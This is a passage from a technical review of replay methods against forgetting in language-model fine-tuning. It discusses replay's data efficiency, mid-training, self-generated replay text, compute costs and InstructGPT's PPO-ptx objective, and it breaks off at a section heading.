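These results concern very small replay samples, whereas even 1% replay in Bethune and colleagues' experiments supplied hundreds of thousands of varied tokens. In those experiments, the average pretraining loss fell steadily as the replay fraction rose. The theory also may not carry over to language models. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) points out that most recent theoretical work on forgetting covers only linear regression. But a replay sample that is large overall may still contain only a few examples of a rare ability. For that ability, the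 conditions are closer to those in which Mahdaviyeh and colleagues found that a little replay can do harm.

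## When replay also improves the new task

Kotha and Liang found that replaying generic web text can make a model better at the new task, even though the text moves the training mixture further from that task. Bethune and colleagues had seen slight gains of this kind in some of their runs. Replay usually seems to protect what the model could already do, but require extra steps or slightly worsen results on the new data.

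Earlier papers also hint that replay can help the new task. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2021) added selected pretraining images when fine-tuning image classifiers and reported better results on eight benchmarks in *Improved Fine-Tuning by Better Leveraging Pre-Training Data*. *OPT-IML* (2022) describes mixing some pretraining text into the instruction tuning of a 30-billion-parameter language model. Results on types of task missing from the tuning data improved until replay reached about 10% and then got worse, and the developers chose 5%. This tested generalization to other tasks, whereas Kotha and Liang's main experiments measure loss on new examples from the fine-tuning source.

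### The same data in a different order

Kotha and Liang trained 150-million-parameter models on C4, a filtered collection of web pages, and on 4 million tokens of target data. The target data came from FineMath (mathematics), StarCoder (code) or Flan (instructions with answers). Each run covered about 4 billion tokens in 1,024 steps.

In the first stage, the model trained only on C4. In the second, it trained on the target data, with a fraction ρ of the steps going to C4. Each stage had its own learning-rate schedule, and the optimizer restarted between them, as it does when a developer fine-tunes a downloaded model. To strengthen the baseline without replay, Kotha and Liang tuned its learning rate and the number of passes over the target data. The models could make 64 passes over this data before overfitting.

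The total number of steps stayed constant, so a longer second stage meant a shorter first one. Four million tokens fill about one step, which gives the following schedules for 64 passes:

| Replay fraction | C4 steps in stage 1 | C4 steps in stage 2 | Target steps in stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 960 | 0 | 64 |
| 50% | 896 | 64 | 64 |
| 75% | 768 | 192 | 64 |
| 87.5% | 512 | 448 | 64 |

Every row has 960 steps of C4 and 64 steps of target data, so if a model with replay does better, extra data or computation cannot explain it. The rows differ only in the order of the data and the learning rate used for each part. At the highest replay fraction, "fine-tuning" takes up half of all training, so the schedule closely resembles introducing the target data halfway through pretraining.

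### Converting loss into data

A drop in loss of 0.1 means little by itself, so Kotha and Liang converted losses into amounts of target data. They first trained reference models with between 4 and 64 million target tokens, mixed evenly through training, and fitted the curve

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}(D) = aD^{b} + c,$$

where D is the number of target tokens. Inverting the curve gives the amount of data that the reference method would need to reach any given loss. The data efficiency of one training method relative to another is the ratio of these amounts:

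$$\frac{\hat{\mathcal{L}}^{-1}(\text{loss with replay})}{\hat{\mathcal{L}}^{-1}(\text{loss without replay})}.$$

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the curve is 2 + 2/√D, with D in millions of tokens. Fine-tuning without replay reaches a loss of 3.0, which corresponds to 4 million tokens. Replay lowers the loss to 2.8, which corresponds to 6.25 million. The data efficiency is 6.25/4, or 1.56, so fine-tuning without replay would need about 56% more target data to reach the same loss.

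The same drop in loss gives a higher data efficiency where the curve is flatter. On this curve, lowering the loss from 2.5 to 2.3 gives a data efficiency of 2.8. A higher data efficiency in one domain therefore doesn't necessarily mean that replay lowered the loss more there.

### Gains in fine-tuning and mid-training

Kotha and Liang also tested mid-training, in which the developer places the target data at the end of pretraining instead of starting a separate stage. The optimizer keeps its state, and the learning rate stays high until it drops steeply over the last 10% of training.

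| Target data | Fine-tuning: gain from replay | Gain from switching to mid-training | Mid-training: gain from replay | Mid-training: gain from best schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan | 1.87× | 2.77× | 2.06× | 4.80× |
| FineMath | 1.49× | 6.37× | 1.85× | 2.49× |
| StarCoder | 1.09× | 9.92× | 1.53× | 1.53× |

The second column of gains compares mid-training with standard fine-tuning, both without replay. The last two columns use mid-training without replay as their baseline, and the final one also allows some target data in the first stage.

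The paper is inconsistent about which domain its largest gains, 1.87 and 2.06, belong to. The abstract names no domain, the caption of the opening figure assigns both to FineMath, and the detailed results assign both to Flan. The table follows the detailed results. The paper's discussion supports assigning the mid-training gain to Flan, because it reports that replay alone achieves 46% of the best schedule's gain on Flan on a logarithmic scale, which matches log 2.06 divided by log 4.80.

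In fine-tuning, replay lowered the loss by a similar amount in all three domains, so much of the spread between 1.09 and 1.87 comes from the shape of the reference curves. When Kotha and Liang repeated the mid-training test at several model sizes, the benefit of replay persisted in larger models.

Switching to mid-training helped more than adding replay did. Few people who download a model can do this, because the learning rate has usually already decayed and the optimizer state is missing. Kotha and Liang ask model developers to release a checkpoint from before the decay, along with the optimizer state.

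### Tests on eight-billion-parameter models

They then fine-tuned two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on material that they expected to be rare in its training. For the web-navigation task WebLINX, they used recorded human demonstrations. Without replay, the model's accuracy was 32.86% in an offline test. Replaying general instruction data improved it by up to 4.5% (presumably percentage points), more than replaying demonstrations from another web-navigation dataset did. This is a little surprising, since the other demonstrations are more similar to the task.

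They trained on 200 million tokens of Basque, which makes up only 0.035% of the web collection Common Crawl, and replayed public text that imitates typical pretraining data. Accuracy on commonsense questions in Basque rose by up to 2%, and a wide range of replay fractions gave some benefit. With more Basque text, replay had less effect on loss, but the accuracy gain remained.

These tests are closer to ordinary practice than the small-model experiments, but less controlled. Pretraining is already finished, so replay adds to the total number of training steps instead of moving some of them out of pretraining. The web-navigation baseline also used the hyperparameters from the original WebLINX paper. A longer or better-tuned run without replay might have closed part of the gap.

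### Two possible causes

Kotha and Liang offer two explanations. One is that early fine-tuning is unstable. The training loss jumps in the first few steps before it falls below its starting value. A lower learning rate makes the jump smaller but leaves the model with a higher final loss. Replay could help by making the change of data less abrupt, or by making fine-tuning longer, which gives the model more time to recover.

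There is little evidence for this. Replay made the jump only slightly smaller, and Kotha and Liang call one form of the hypothesis "relatively vague". The mid-training results also count somewhat against the hypothesis. Mid-training has no optimizer reset or second rise in learning rate, two likely causes of a jump, yet replay still improved data efficiency by 1.53 to 2.06 times.

The other explanation is that the model overfits to a small, noisy sample. Kotha and Liang illustrate this with a linear regression in 400 dimensions. Pretraining has learned one weight vector, and the new task has a slightly different one. Fine-tuning learns a correction from n examples whose answers contain random noise. When n is below 400, many corrections fit the examples exactly, and fine-tuning picks the smallest.

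If pretraining has learned its own vector perfectly, the standard formula for this kind of regression gives an expected squared error of

$$40\left(1-\frac{n}{400}\right)+\frac{n}{399-n}.$$

The first term is the part of the correction that the examples do not determine, and the second comes from fitting the noise. The error is 40 with no fine-tuning, 13 with 300 examples, and 44 with 390. Fine-tuning on 390 examples is worse than not fine-tuning because the model can only just fit all the noisy answers, and it needs large, wrong corrections to do so.

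Replayed examples come from the old task, which needs no correction. Adding them stops the model from making large corrections to fit noise, but also pulls it away from the new task's true weights. In Kotha and Liang's simulations, replay helped when there were some new examples but not too many.

In the same regression, a ridge penalty, which directly penalizes large corrections, worked much better than replay. This suggests that weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, might work as well as replay in real models. But weight decay had a small, noisy effect in the 150-million-parameter models, and it improved web navigation by less than 2%. This isn't quite a fair test of the theory, because weight decay pulls weights toward zero, while the ridge penalty pulls them toward their pretrained values. A penalty on distance from the pretrained weights would be a closer test.

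*The Finetuner's Fallacy* provides separate evidence that overfitting matters. When its billion-parameter models were trained on about 300 million tokens from a specialized field, loss on unseen text from that field began to rise after roughly five passes, and replay slowed the rise. Overfitting is therefore the better supported of the two explanations, though nobody has shown that it accounts for the whole gain.

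### When the target data are already familiar

A developer who controls pretraining can also move some of the target data into the first stage. Kotha and Liang varied both this share and the replay fraction. When they reserved all the code for the second stage, choosing the right replay fraction was important. When they moved 75% of the code into the first stage, replay no longer helped and sometimes increased the loss on code. Replay also helped much less on FineMath and Flan when some of the target data was in the first stage.

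This pattern fits either explanation. A model that has already trained on code faces a smaller change when the second stage begins and makes fewer passes over code at the end, so replay has less to correct. But replay still fills some of the last steps with text with hardly any code, when the falling learning rate brings the fastest improvement.

Kotha and Liang conclude that replay should help most when the target is rare in pretraining. Their results support this within each domain but not across domains. Code is the rarest of the three targets because C4's filter removes pages with curly braces, yet StarCoder had the smallest gains in data efficiency and tolerated less replay than the other two. Rarity may be a reason to try replay, but it does not predict how much replay will help.

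In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) trained models of 70 and 160 million parameters on C4, introduced code at different points, and then fine-tuned the models. When they introduced code early, a mixture with 80% code gave the lowest loss on the coding task. When they introduced it only after 105 billion of the 128 billion tokens, 80% code did much worse than 10%. So the later new data are introduced, the more general text the model seems to need alongside them.

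Liu and colleagues also compared training on a mixture of 20% code and 80% C4 with switching completely to code. After fine-tuning on Python, the 160-million-parameter model had a loss of 2.13 on Python with the mixture and 2.22 with the switch. Its loss on C4 was 5.08 with the mixture and 5.37 with the switch. The switched model did worse on both even though it had trained on about twice as much code, roughly 45 billion tokens against 23 billion. However, the mixture began after 12.6 billion tokens and the switch after 83 billion, so the mixture's advantage could come from keeping general text, introducing code earlier, or both.

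### Replay or early exposure

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* argues that a developer with specialized data should start using it during pretraining, and that replay in fine-tuning cannot make up for leaving it out. Its main experiments pretrain billion-parameter models on up to 200 billion tokens, nearly all of them general text. Between 0.1% and 5% of the tokens come from a specialized dataset of about 300 million tokens, in music, chemistry or mathematical proofs. At 5% of 200 billion tokens, pretraining covers the dataset about 33 times. These models and a comparison model pretrained only on general text are then fine-tuned on the specialized dataset until their loss on unseen text stops improving.

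| Specialized data | Reduction in final loss | Reduction in pretraining tokens needed for the same loss | Share of gap to a 3-billion-parameter model closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 2.0% | 1.75× | 81% |
| Mathematical proofs | 1.5% | 1.56× | 133% |
| Chemistry | 0.8% | 1.40× | 23% |

The smaller model with early exposure to proofs did better on them than a model three times its size that was trained on proofs only during fine-tuning. Early exposure also reduced forgetting, because the model started fine-tuning with a lower loss on the new field and so needed to change less.

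The direct comparison with replay used only the music data. Replaying 10% general text improved the final loss of the model without early exposure, which confirms Kotha and Liang's finding in a larger model. But its loss stayed well above that of the model with early exposure and no replay, and 20% replay did not close the gap. The comparison doesn't show how much higher fractions would have helped, and Kotha and Liang tested fractions up to 87.5%.

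Early exposure could make the final result worse when there were only 3 million tokens of music, because long pretraining repeated the data so often that the models overfitted. With 30 million tokens, it was better to wait until the last 20 billion tokens of pretraining and then mix in 1% music. The best share fell as pretraining grew longer, from 10% in runs of under 30 billion tokens to 2% beyond about 240 billion.

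The two papers' results differ on which data should come early. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, early exposure helped most with music and proofs, the fields furthest from web text. In Kotha and Liang's mid-training tests, code was the furthest from web text, but moving some of it earlier gave no benefit beyond replay. One possible reason is that a high replay fraction already spreads the target data over a long final stage. With the 32 passes Kotha and Liang used in mid-training, 87.5% replay stretches that stage over the last quarter of training, which is effectively early exposure.

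Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, found a different benefit, which was less forgetting during later fine-tuning. They pretrained 135-million-parameter models with between none and all of a music dataset mixed in, using each example at most once. They then trained each model on the music until it stopped improving, and fine-tuned it on chemistry. Before the chemistry stage, the models had almost the same loss on music, but afterwards those that had seen more music during pretraining had forgotten less of it.

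Feng and colleagues allowed only one pass over the music in total. Saving all of it for the second stage gave the best immediate result, but using some of it during pretraining gave the best result after later training on chemistry. They may have seen no immediate gain from early exposure because they made only a single early pass, while *The Finetuner's Fallacy* used dozens. Combining early exposure with replay of 1% general text in the second stage further improved the balance between learning the final task and keeping the earlier one, though the effect was weaker at a billion parameters.

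### What replay costs

Because the number of steps grows as 1/(1 − ρ), the cost of replay rises slowly at first and then steeply:

| Replay fraction | Steps compared with no replay |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11× |
| 20% | 1.25× |
| 50% | 2× |
| 75% | 4× |
| 87.5% | 8× |

Kotha and Liang consider this acceptable for most supervised fine-tuning, where good examples are usually scarcer than computation. For example, one pass over 200 million Basque tokens with 50% replay means processing 400 million tokens, a tenth of the number used in a full training run of their small models. Early exposure takes more computation than replay unless the developer was going to pretrain a model anyway. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* estimates that pretraining a specialized billion-parameter model takes less total computation than fine-tuning an existing 3-billion-parameter one only after about a trillion tokens of use,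 when running the smaller model has saved enough computation to offset its training.

In mid-training on hundreds of billions of tokens, the extra steps for replay take a lot of compute. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia prepared two models for software work with 20% replay, which came to about 100 billion of the 500 billion tokens in the longest run. The team also tried 40%, which would take a third more steps than 20% for the same new data, and saw no clear benefit. They used replay to keep general abilities from declining and do not report a run without it, so their results don't show whether replay also made the models better at software work.

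## Replay when the pretraining data is unavailable

Most released models come with their weights but not their training data, so a developer who wants to use replay needs a substitute. This can be a similar public corpus, data from a post-training stage (the tuning that follows pretraining), or text that the model generates before fine-tuning starts.

### Public text in place of the original

Kotha and Liang used public text from SlimPajama and the chat collection UltraChat in place of Meta's own data in their tests on Llama 3.1 8B. The risk is that the public text differs enough from the original data to act as a second new task.

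*Forgetting in Language Models* describes a case where this seems to have happened. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting on three benchmarks of science and general knowledge. They replayed pretraining data from OLMo 3, whose corpus is public. Next-token training on this data caused more forgetting than fine-tuning without replay, but a KL penalty on the same data almost eliminated forgetting. The next-token loss trains the model to predict OLMo's corpus, whereas the KL penalty only discourages changes in the model's existing predictions, so public text can work well for the penalty even when it is unsuitable for next-token training.

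Training on a public corpus can also harm a model when there is no new task. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B only on text from Common Corpus, a public multilingual collection, at a very low learning rate. The model's scores on comprehension tests rose slightly, but its score on HumanEval, a test of Python programming, fell substantially. They made 40 passes over 5 million tokens, which is far more repetition than replay usually involves, so the drop may be a different size in typical replay.

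### Data from post-training

Some developers publish their instruction-tuning data, which covers many of the abilities that chat users notice but less of what the model learned in pretraining. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Alpaca-7b, a chat model built from 52,000 instruction examples, on five further tasks in turn. Without replay, its win rate on a test of open-ended answers fell from 21.1% to 8.8%, and its MMLU accuracy fell from 41.0% to 34.1%. Replaying 10% of the instruction data brought the win rate back to 20.1% but MMLU accuracy only to 36.4%.

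If the prompts are public but the model's original answers are not, the model can answer the prompts again. *On-Policy Distillation*, from Thinking Machines, describes training Qwen3-8B on a company's internal documents. Training on the documents alone raised its accuracy on questions about the company from 18% to 43%, but lowered its IFEval score from 85% to 45%. Thinking Machines then mixed in Qwen3-8B's own answers to prompts from Tulu 3, a public chat dataset. With 70% documents and 30% chat, the model scored 79% on IFEval and 36% on the company questions. Answers from Qwen3-8B preserved chat ability better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B.

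### From pseudorehearsal to self-generated text

Robins's pseudorehearsal used random inputs, but random strings of tokens would reveal little about a language model's ordinary behavior. A language model can generate realistic inputs itself, because it assigns probabilities to whole texts. Earlier work on generative replay used a generative model to create examples of old tasks, and with a language model the same network can be both the generator and the learner.

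Huang and colleagues' method, self-synthesized rehearsal, is for a model that learns several tasks in sequence. It generates replay data for an old task in four steps:

1. Show the original base model two examples of the old task and have it write new ones.
2. Discard its answers and have the most recently tuned model answer the new questions.
3. Group the results into 20 clusters and keep those nearest the cluster centers.
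4. Mix them into the data for the next task.

The base model writes the questions because fine-tuning tends to weaken a model's ability to continue a pattern from examples. On five tasks in three orders, Llama-2-7b's final score, which measures overlap with reference answers, averaged 19.0 without replay, 50.3 with 10% of the real old data, and 52.2 with synthetic data. The synthetic-data score was close to the 53.1 from training on all the tasks together.

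The improvement over real data seems to come from the answers, since replay worked better when Huang and colleagues kept the real questions but replaced the real answers with the model's own. Skipping step 2 made forgetting much worse, but replacing the clustering with random selection made little difference. The method still needs a few examples of each old task, although questions without answers were enough. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) extends the idea to a released model whose instruction data is unavailable, reconstructing that data from the model and mixing it with the new data.

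### Sampling with no prompt

A simpler method needs no old examples at all. The developer gives the starting model only the marker that opens a text and lets it continue. Bansal and Sanghavi (2025), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, derive this from a KL penalty. Write $p_0$ for the starting model and $p_\theta$ for the model during fine-tuning. The KL divergence between them over all possible texts is

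$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_0}[\log p_0(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_0}[-\log p_\theta(x)].$$

Fine-tuning does not affect the first term. The second is the ordinary next-token loss on texts sampled from the starting model, so training on those texts penalizes drift from that model without requiring the original corpus.

The full procedure is:

1. Sample texts from the starting model and save them.
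2. Optionally, filter them for quality or variety.
3. Mix them with the new data, or process them in separate batches.
4. Minimize $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ft}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{replay}}$, where the replay loss uses either the sampled tokens or the starting model's full output probabilities.

To compare the two replay losses, suppose the starting model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The model computes these probabilities from a score for each token. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score is the model's current probability for that token minus its target probability. When training on a sampled token, the target is 1 for that token and 0 for the others, while the KL penalty uses the starting model's probabilities as targets. The table shows the gradients before the model has changed.

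| Replay loss | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, on any text | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sampled token, when token 1 comes up | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Sampled token, averaged over many samples from the model | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Next token in a public corpus that has them 50%, 40% and 10% of the time | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |

On the model's own text, the token loss and the KL penalty agree on average, but the token loss is noisier because it uses single tokens. On the public corpus, the token loss moves the model away from its starting point even on average, which fits the Verilog result. The noise on the model's own text may matter in practice, since Thinking Machines found that fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on only its own outputs lowered its IFEval score. The KL penalty avoids this noise but requires running a frozen copy of the starting model alongside the one in training.

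Filtering the generated texts changes what the loss preserves, because the remaining texts are no longer a fair sample of the model's behavior. It can still help when the goal is to preserve performance on particular tasks. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had the current model answer prompts from earlier tasks, scored the answers and replayed the best. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned eight tasks in sequence without replay, its scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.9 points. Replay equal to 1% of each new dataset reduced the drop to 4.3 points with the original answers and 2.3 with the model's own best answers. Ranking answers by the model's own confidence, which doesn't require known correct answers, worked about as well.

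Replaying the low-scoring answers was worse than replaying the original ones. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the benefit comes from training on the model's own distribution. But the model wrote the low-scoring answers too, so the result mainly shows that replaying the model's own text is not enough for these tasks unless the text is filtered.

### Capacity, learning rate and replay

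*Forgetting in Language Models* tests self-generated replay most directly and examines when replay fails. In one demonstration, a model with 2 million parameters learned to add numbers, reverse digits, sort digits and add modulo 1,000, one task after another. With ordinary training, its accuracy on earlier tasks collapsed. When the researchers had the model generate problems from earlier tasks before each new task and replayed them, the forgetting disappeared.

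The paper's experiments with English and Spanish showed that replay can work this well only if the model has spare capacity. The paper cites estimates that language models store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a 6-million-parameter model holds at most 3 megabytes. When the researchers trained English models toward a fixed loss on Spanish, every model reached it with a weak KL penalty but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, small or heavily pretrained models had not reached it after 100 passes through the data.

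Models with spare capacity can still forget if the learning rate is too high. In another experiment, the researchers pretrained 6-million-parameter models to a loss of 3.2 on English and fine-tuned them to the same loss on Spanish at different learning rates. Differences in forgetting therefore could not come from some runs learning less Spanish. Lower fine-tuning rates reduced forgetting with or without replay. Higher pretraining rates also reduced it.

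Lowering the fine-tuning learning rate η eventually stopped helping. At low rates, halving it only doubled the number of steps. The curvature of the loss adds an error proportional to η² at each step, and the number of steps grows as 1/η, so the total error from curvature shrinks in proportion to η. The remaining error comes from the conflict between the old and new gradients, which smaller steps do not remove.

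Replay adds the gradient from the old texts to each update, so it does address that conflict. With replay, the researchers could train at a high learning rate and reach the Spanish target much sooner, without the forgetting that this rate otherwise caused. For speed, they put old and new texts in the same batch and used the plain next-token loss. Most of the paper's models have fewer than 50 million parameters. The only test on a model above a billion parameters, which used Llama, did not vary the learning rate.

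### Self-generated text compared with real pretraining data

In the paper's most realistic comparison with real pretraining data, the researchers took a 205-million-parameter model pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web text and fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. With a KL penalty, self-generated text prevented forgetting as well as real pretraining text did. With the next-token loss instead, it did only slightly worse. Self-generated text also matched the OLMo data in the Verilog test under the KL penalty. Given only the opening marker, Llama still wrote text resembling web pages and code, even though its developers had trained it to chat after pretraining.

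Bansal and Sanghavi found that replaying text generated by the model itself worked better than replaying real pretraining data. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B, an earlier open model, on mathematics problems and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The average in the table covers common sense, MMLU, BIG-Bench Hard and a collection of human exams.

| Text added to the mathematics data | Average on old benchmarks | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
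|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 29.5 | 25.6 | 1.6 |
| None | 23.6 | 11.5 | 29.5 |
| Real pretraining text | 24.7 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| The model's own text | 28.2 | 23.2 | 29.3 |

The last row shows the best result from several amounts of self-generated text. When the amount equaled that of the real text, the scores were 27.4 on the old benchmarks and 26.0 on GSM8K, still well ahead of the scores with real text. But nearly all of the difference on the old benchmarks comes from BIG-Bench Hard. On common sense, the two kinds of text scored within 0.3 points, and on MMLU the model's scores were at chance from the start. Bansal and Sanghavi suspect that real pretraining text is too noisy. A safer conclusion from the two papers is that self-generated text works at least as well as real text for the abilities they measured.

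A small amount of self-generated text was enough. With a tenth as much self-generated text as mathematics data, the model scored 27.6 on the old benchmarks and 28.4 on GSM8K. Using twice as much self-generated text as mathematics data lowered the GSM8K score to 22.5. Sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely tokens, made little difference between 0.6 and 1.2.

Text from another model is a weaker substitute than the model's own text. When Alemohammad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on text from four models, its own text gave the best results, followed by text from Qwen2.5-7B. Text from the more capable Qwen3-8B did worse, and text from Llama-3.2-1B often did harm. The average probability that Qwen2.5-0.5B gave to a text did not explain this ranking.

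### Original and synthetic replay in Jupiter-N

*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes how the British company Locai Labs adapted Nvidia's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super to the Welsh language, British culture and work in a computer terminal. Nvidia has published Nemotron's training data, so Drayson used original data for replay alongside text generated by the model itself.

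| Part of the mixture | Examples | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| New: terminal sessions | 30,000 | 595.9 |
| New: Welsh translations and conversations | 57,500 | 45.7 |
| New: British culture and the model's identity | 3,410 | 1.6 |
| Replay: Nvidia's original instruction data | 15,000 | 52.0 |
| Replay: Nemotron's answers to UltraChat prompts | 8,200 | 13.3 |
| Replay: Nemotron's reasoning traces | 2,060 | 3.3 |

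Replay makes up 22% of the examples but about 10% of the tokens, because the terminal sessions are much longer than the replay examples. None of the replay data is raw pretraining text. Its synthetic part includes answers with and without written reasoning, to preserve the model's ability to answer both ways.

Jupiter-N scored 52.7% on a terminal benchmark, up from Nemotron's 43.6%, and 61.3% on a Welsh version of MMLU, up from 56.0%. GSM8K was almost unchanged, at 94.0% against 93.6%, and instruction following stayed level or improved. These results fit Drayson's view that replay prevented forgetting, but there was no 120-billion-parameter run without replay. Training also used a low learning rate, made only one pass through the data and updated only a small set of added weights. These choices may have limited forgetting even without replay.

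The closest thing to an ablation is a series of trial runs on a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron. Fine-tuning without synthetic replay lowered IFEval from 88.7% to 86.1% and GSM8K from 85.8% to 81.7%. With synthetic replay, IFEval was 88.2% and GSM8K was 81.1%. The replayed prompts were about chat and following instructions, which may explain why replay helped there and not in mathematics. However, Drayson changed other training settings between runs and warns against treating them as controlled comparisons. In a later series with reasoning turned off, IFEval fell from 83.7% to 76.9% as Drayson added Welsh data, despite the synthetic replay.

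### What a substitute can miss

Text sampled from a model contains mostly what the model writes often, so it may miss rarer knowledge. Alemohammad and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B only on its own text and tested whether it could still complete passages from its pretraining data word for word. The number it could complete fell from about 540 to 34 out of 30,000 text passages, and from about 2,660 to 1,390 out of 10,000 code passages. Scores on common benchmarks held steady or rose. Losing memorized passages may be welcome for privacy, but the result shows that self-generated text can fail to protect specific knowledge even when benchmark scores don't drop.

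More common abilities can also decline. Llama-3.2-1B's programming score fell after training on its own text, as it did with Common Corpus. Bansal and Sanghavi also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on medical questions. Self-generated text restored its mathematics scores, but on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, it recovered only 1.0 of the 5.6 points lost.

Sampling settings can make the gaps worse. Bansal and Sanghavi used top-p sampling at 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens, up to 5% of the total probability. If all the likely openings of texts in a rare language fall within that 5%, the model will never start a text in that language, however many samples the developer draws. A developer who knows which ability is at risk can choose prompts that exercise it, as Drayson did with chat prompts from UltraChat, but this doesn't help with abilities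 that nobody thought to test.

Self-generated text also contains the model's mistakes. Sampling at temperature 1 reproduces them at their original rate, but a lower temperature makes common mistakes more common. If a model chooses between two one-token answers and picks the wrong one 60% of the time, it will pick it 69% of the time at temperature 0.5. Replay would then reinforce the mistake. Filtering by correctness avoids this for questions with known answers, but ranking by confidence can favor confident mistakes.

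If a model is fine-tuned repeatedly and each round takes its replay data from the latest model, the data will be missing anything that model has already forgotten. Saving samples from the original model avoids this for the original abilities, but the developer still needs new samples for each task learned since.

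## Adding the pretraining loss to reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to earn a high score, not to predict text, so a developer who wants to keep the pretraining objective has to add it as a separate term. OpenAI did this with InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that RLHF alone made GPT-3 worse at reading comprehension and translation. This decline is an example of an alignment tax, the ability a model loses on other tasks when it is trained to behave as people want. Their remedy, PPO-ptx, trains the model on pretraining text and on the reward at the same time.

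### From human rankings to a reward

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and most of the prompts came from customers who had tried earlier models. Training had three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 trained on these demonstrations.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine model responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from the rankings to give any response a score.
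3. The model from the first stage wrote responses to about 31,000 customer prompts. The reward model scored them, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusted the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely.

For a prompt x with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, the reward model minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

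The reward model uses the difference between two responses' scores to predict how often a contractor would prefer the higher-scoring one. The predicted rate is 73% for a one-point difference and 95% for a three-point difference.

In the third stage, PPO compares each response's reward with the reward that another network, the value function, predicted. It makes the response more likely if the reward was higher than predicted and less likely if it was lower. To keep each update small, PPO removes the incentive to go further once a token's probability has moved more than 20% in the desired direction.

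### The three terms of PPO-ptx

PPO-ptx maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\mathrm{RL}},\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big],$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the supervised stage.

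- **The reward**, r(x, y), is the reward model's score for the response y that the model has just written to the prompt x.
- **The KL penalty** compares the probability of that response under the current model and under the frozen copy. Averaged over responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two models. With OpenAI's setting of β = 0.02, a response that has become 22,000 times as likely as it was (a log ratio of 10) loses 0.2 points of reward.
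- **The pretraining term** is the log-likelihood of text z from GPT-3's pretraining data. Raising it is the same as lowering the pretraining loss, with a strength set by γ.

Setting γ to zero gives ordinary PPO with a KL penalty. Unlike the pretraining term, the penalty guards against errors in the reward model, which only approximates human judgment. A policy that moves too far from the responses the reward model was trained on can produce responses that score well but read badly.

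### One update

Training proceeds in rounds. With OpenAI's settings, one round goes as follows:

1. Draw 512 prompts and have the current model write a response to each. Each prompt with its response is one episode.
2. Score the responses with the reward model and subtract the KL penalty.
3. Split the episodes at random into eight groups of 64.
4. For the first group, compute the PPO gradient.
5. Draw 512 texts from the pretraining data, eight for each episode in the group. Compute the gradient of their log-likelihood and multiply it by γ = 27.8.
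6. Add the two gradients together and update the weights once.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for the other seven groups, then start a new round.

The full run has 256,000 episodes, which works out to about 4,000 weight updates and 2 million pretraining texts. The pretraining and reward terms have different units and gradient sizes, so the coefficient of 27.8 does not mean that pretraining matters 28 times as much as the reward.

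PPO-ptx uses eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning example, a replay fraction of 89%. This isn't directly comparable to the 1% to 5% that was often enough in supervised fine-tuning, because the fraction in ordinary replay determines both how much old text the model sees and how strongly that text counts. In PPO-ptx, γ sets the strength, and the eight-to-one ratio determines how precisely each update estimates the pretraining gradient.

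OpenAI also used replay in the supervised stage. The models that entered RL had first made two passes through the demonstrations with 10% pretraining data mixed in. Ouyang and colleagues tried fractions of 0%, 10% and 50% and found that 10% gave the best starting point for RL, although the choice made little difference to the final models. Ordinary PPO and PPO-ptx both started from models trained this way, so comparing them tests only the pretraining term in the RL stage.

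### How much of the tax it removed

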